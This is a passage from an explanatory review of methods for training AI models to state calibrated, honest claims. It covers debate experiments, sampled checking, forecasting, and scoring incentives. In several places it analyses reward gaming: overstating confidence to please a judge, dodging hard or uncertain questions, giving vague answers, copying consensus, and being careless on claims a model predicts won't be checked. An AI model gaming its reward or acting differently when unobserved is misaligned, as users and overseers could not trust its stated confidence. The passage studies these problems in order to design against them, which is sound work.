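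In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play this game. The prover and estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, and debated answers to questions about long passages. Stronger commercial models stood in for the human judge. The researchers trained the estimator with the Brier penalty in every iteration and updated the prover with GRPO in every fifth iteration.

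Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much in up to 100 iterations. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without clear improvement. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 iterations.

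A sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version suggests why. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

Guan and Hou write that their results don't refute the theory, but they also call the failures structural and not merely a matter of scale. They have little evidence for the second claim. The theory assumes a prover that can break a claim into relevant parts and answer them correctly, which these models apparently couldn't do. The theory also describes the play that should eventually emerge, but this prover had barely changed after about twenty updates. The debates were short and included no deliberate test of hidden errors.

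The estimator's failure is especially weak evidence against the game's incentives, because the researchers trained it directly on labelled subclaims. Damani and colleagues had improved calibration with the same penalty, using a larger model and reliable answers, so noisy labels and small models are a likelier explanation than a flaw in the rules of debate. But the experiment shows that a proof about ideal players doesn't give developers a working training method.

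*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a successor that may be easier to train. The opponent either shows that the argument is too fragile or challenges a randomly chosen part of it. Suppose a debater claims that two thirds of published papers support his view, when no more than half do. He must be misrepresenting at least a sixth of all papers, so checking a random paper he cited has at least a one in four chance of exposing him. Ten such checks would catch him about 94% of the time.

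Under these rules, honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does, while the estimator in the older protocol may need a strategy tailored to its opponent. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they offer only proofs and no experiments. The chance of exposure also shrinks with each layer of the argument. If the chance is one in four at every layer, a single check through three layers succeeds one time in 64, and it takes about 190 checks to reach a 95% chance of exposure.

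### Claims that are rarely or never checked

None of these methods directly scores a claim if nobody learns whether it is true. A developer might check a random sample of claims and increase the rewards and penalties for those. In the earlier model of occasional checks, if the judge likes confidence and somebody checks one claim in ten, the AI scores best by presenting a claim with a 0.6 chance of being true as certain. If the penalty on checked claims is ten times larger, it scores best by stating a probability of about 0.83. The reward for being right should grow by the same factor, or the AI may start giving up on hard questions, as happened in the experiments by Tan and colleagues.

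Asking for reasons and probabilities separately would probably help more. The judge would see only the reasons, and the probability would affect the reward only when somebody checked the claim. The model would then gain nothing from a judge's preference for high numbers, so 0.6 would be the best report even if checks were rare. Leng and colleagues already hide the stated confidence from the reward model, but they then score it against the reward model's rating rather than the truth.

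The model's reasons can still sound certain or include invented evidence. A second model could remove unsupported certainty before the judge reads them, as in the system by Gu and colleagues, but the measured benefit of that step could have been due to chance. The sampled checks should therefore cover the evidence as well as the conclusion. They should also be hard to predict, because if a model can recognise which claims will be checked, the checks won't discourage careless claims elsewhere.

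For claims about the distant future, a developer could store the forecasts and score them when the outcomes arrive. By then the developer will usually have replaced the model, so the scores could only help train a later one. Asking about events that happened after the model's training data ended is quicker because the outcomes are already known, but these questions can look ahead only as far as the time that has passed since the data ended. It is unknown whether calibration on one-year forecasts carries over to twenty-year forecasts. Damani and colleagues' results on unfamiliar tasks suggest that some of it might, but that a good deal of overconfidence would remain.

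### Vague answers and borrowed opinions

Rewarding calibration can also make answers less useful. If the model can choose what to claim, a reward of p² favours the claim most likely to be true. In the growth example, "within half a point of 1%" has a 38% chance of being right and earns 0.14 on average. "Between −2% and 4%" is almost certain to be right and earns 0.99, but gives the user little information. Developers can prevent this by setting the question and the required precision, which is harder in open conversation.

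*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes similar problems with human forecasters. When a site ranks forecasters by their average Brier score, they can gain by skipping uncertain questions. Someone with an average penalty of 0.16 should answer only if the event's probability is below 20% or above 80%. Any other question will probably worsen her average, even if she knows the exact probability. A model that could decline questions without penalty would have the same incentive, and would answer least often where a good estimate is most valuable.

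Other scoring systems encourage people to copy the consensus. Suppose a site takes each forecaster's penalty, subtracts the average penalty of the other forecasters, and adds up the results over many questions. Two people put the chance of an event at 0.4 and 0.8, and a third, who knows nothing about it, copies their average of 0.6.

| Outcome | Average penalty of the two | Penalty for copying their average | Advantage from copying |
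|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

A forecaster who copies the consensus gains either way, and so has an incentive to copy on every question. One of the two authors, who was among the top 50 forecasters on the site Metaculus, thought that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by thoughtlessly repeating the community's median forecast. Sempere and Lawsen add that copying makes the consensus slower to respond to news, because many copiers don't return to update their forecasts.

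An AI model trained this way could become well calibrated yet add nothing to what people already believed. One solution is to compare its penalty with that of the consensus forecast rather than with the average penalty of the individual forecasters. A model that copies the consensus then scores exactly zero, and a model still does best by reporting what it believes. But the reward for small improvements is tiny. If the consensus is 0.5 and the model correctly says 0.6, it gains only 0.01 per question on average, and distinguishing that gain clearly from luck would take nearly 400 independent questions of this kind.
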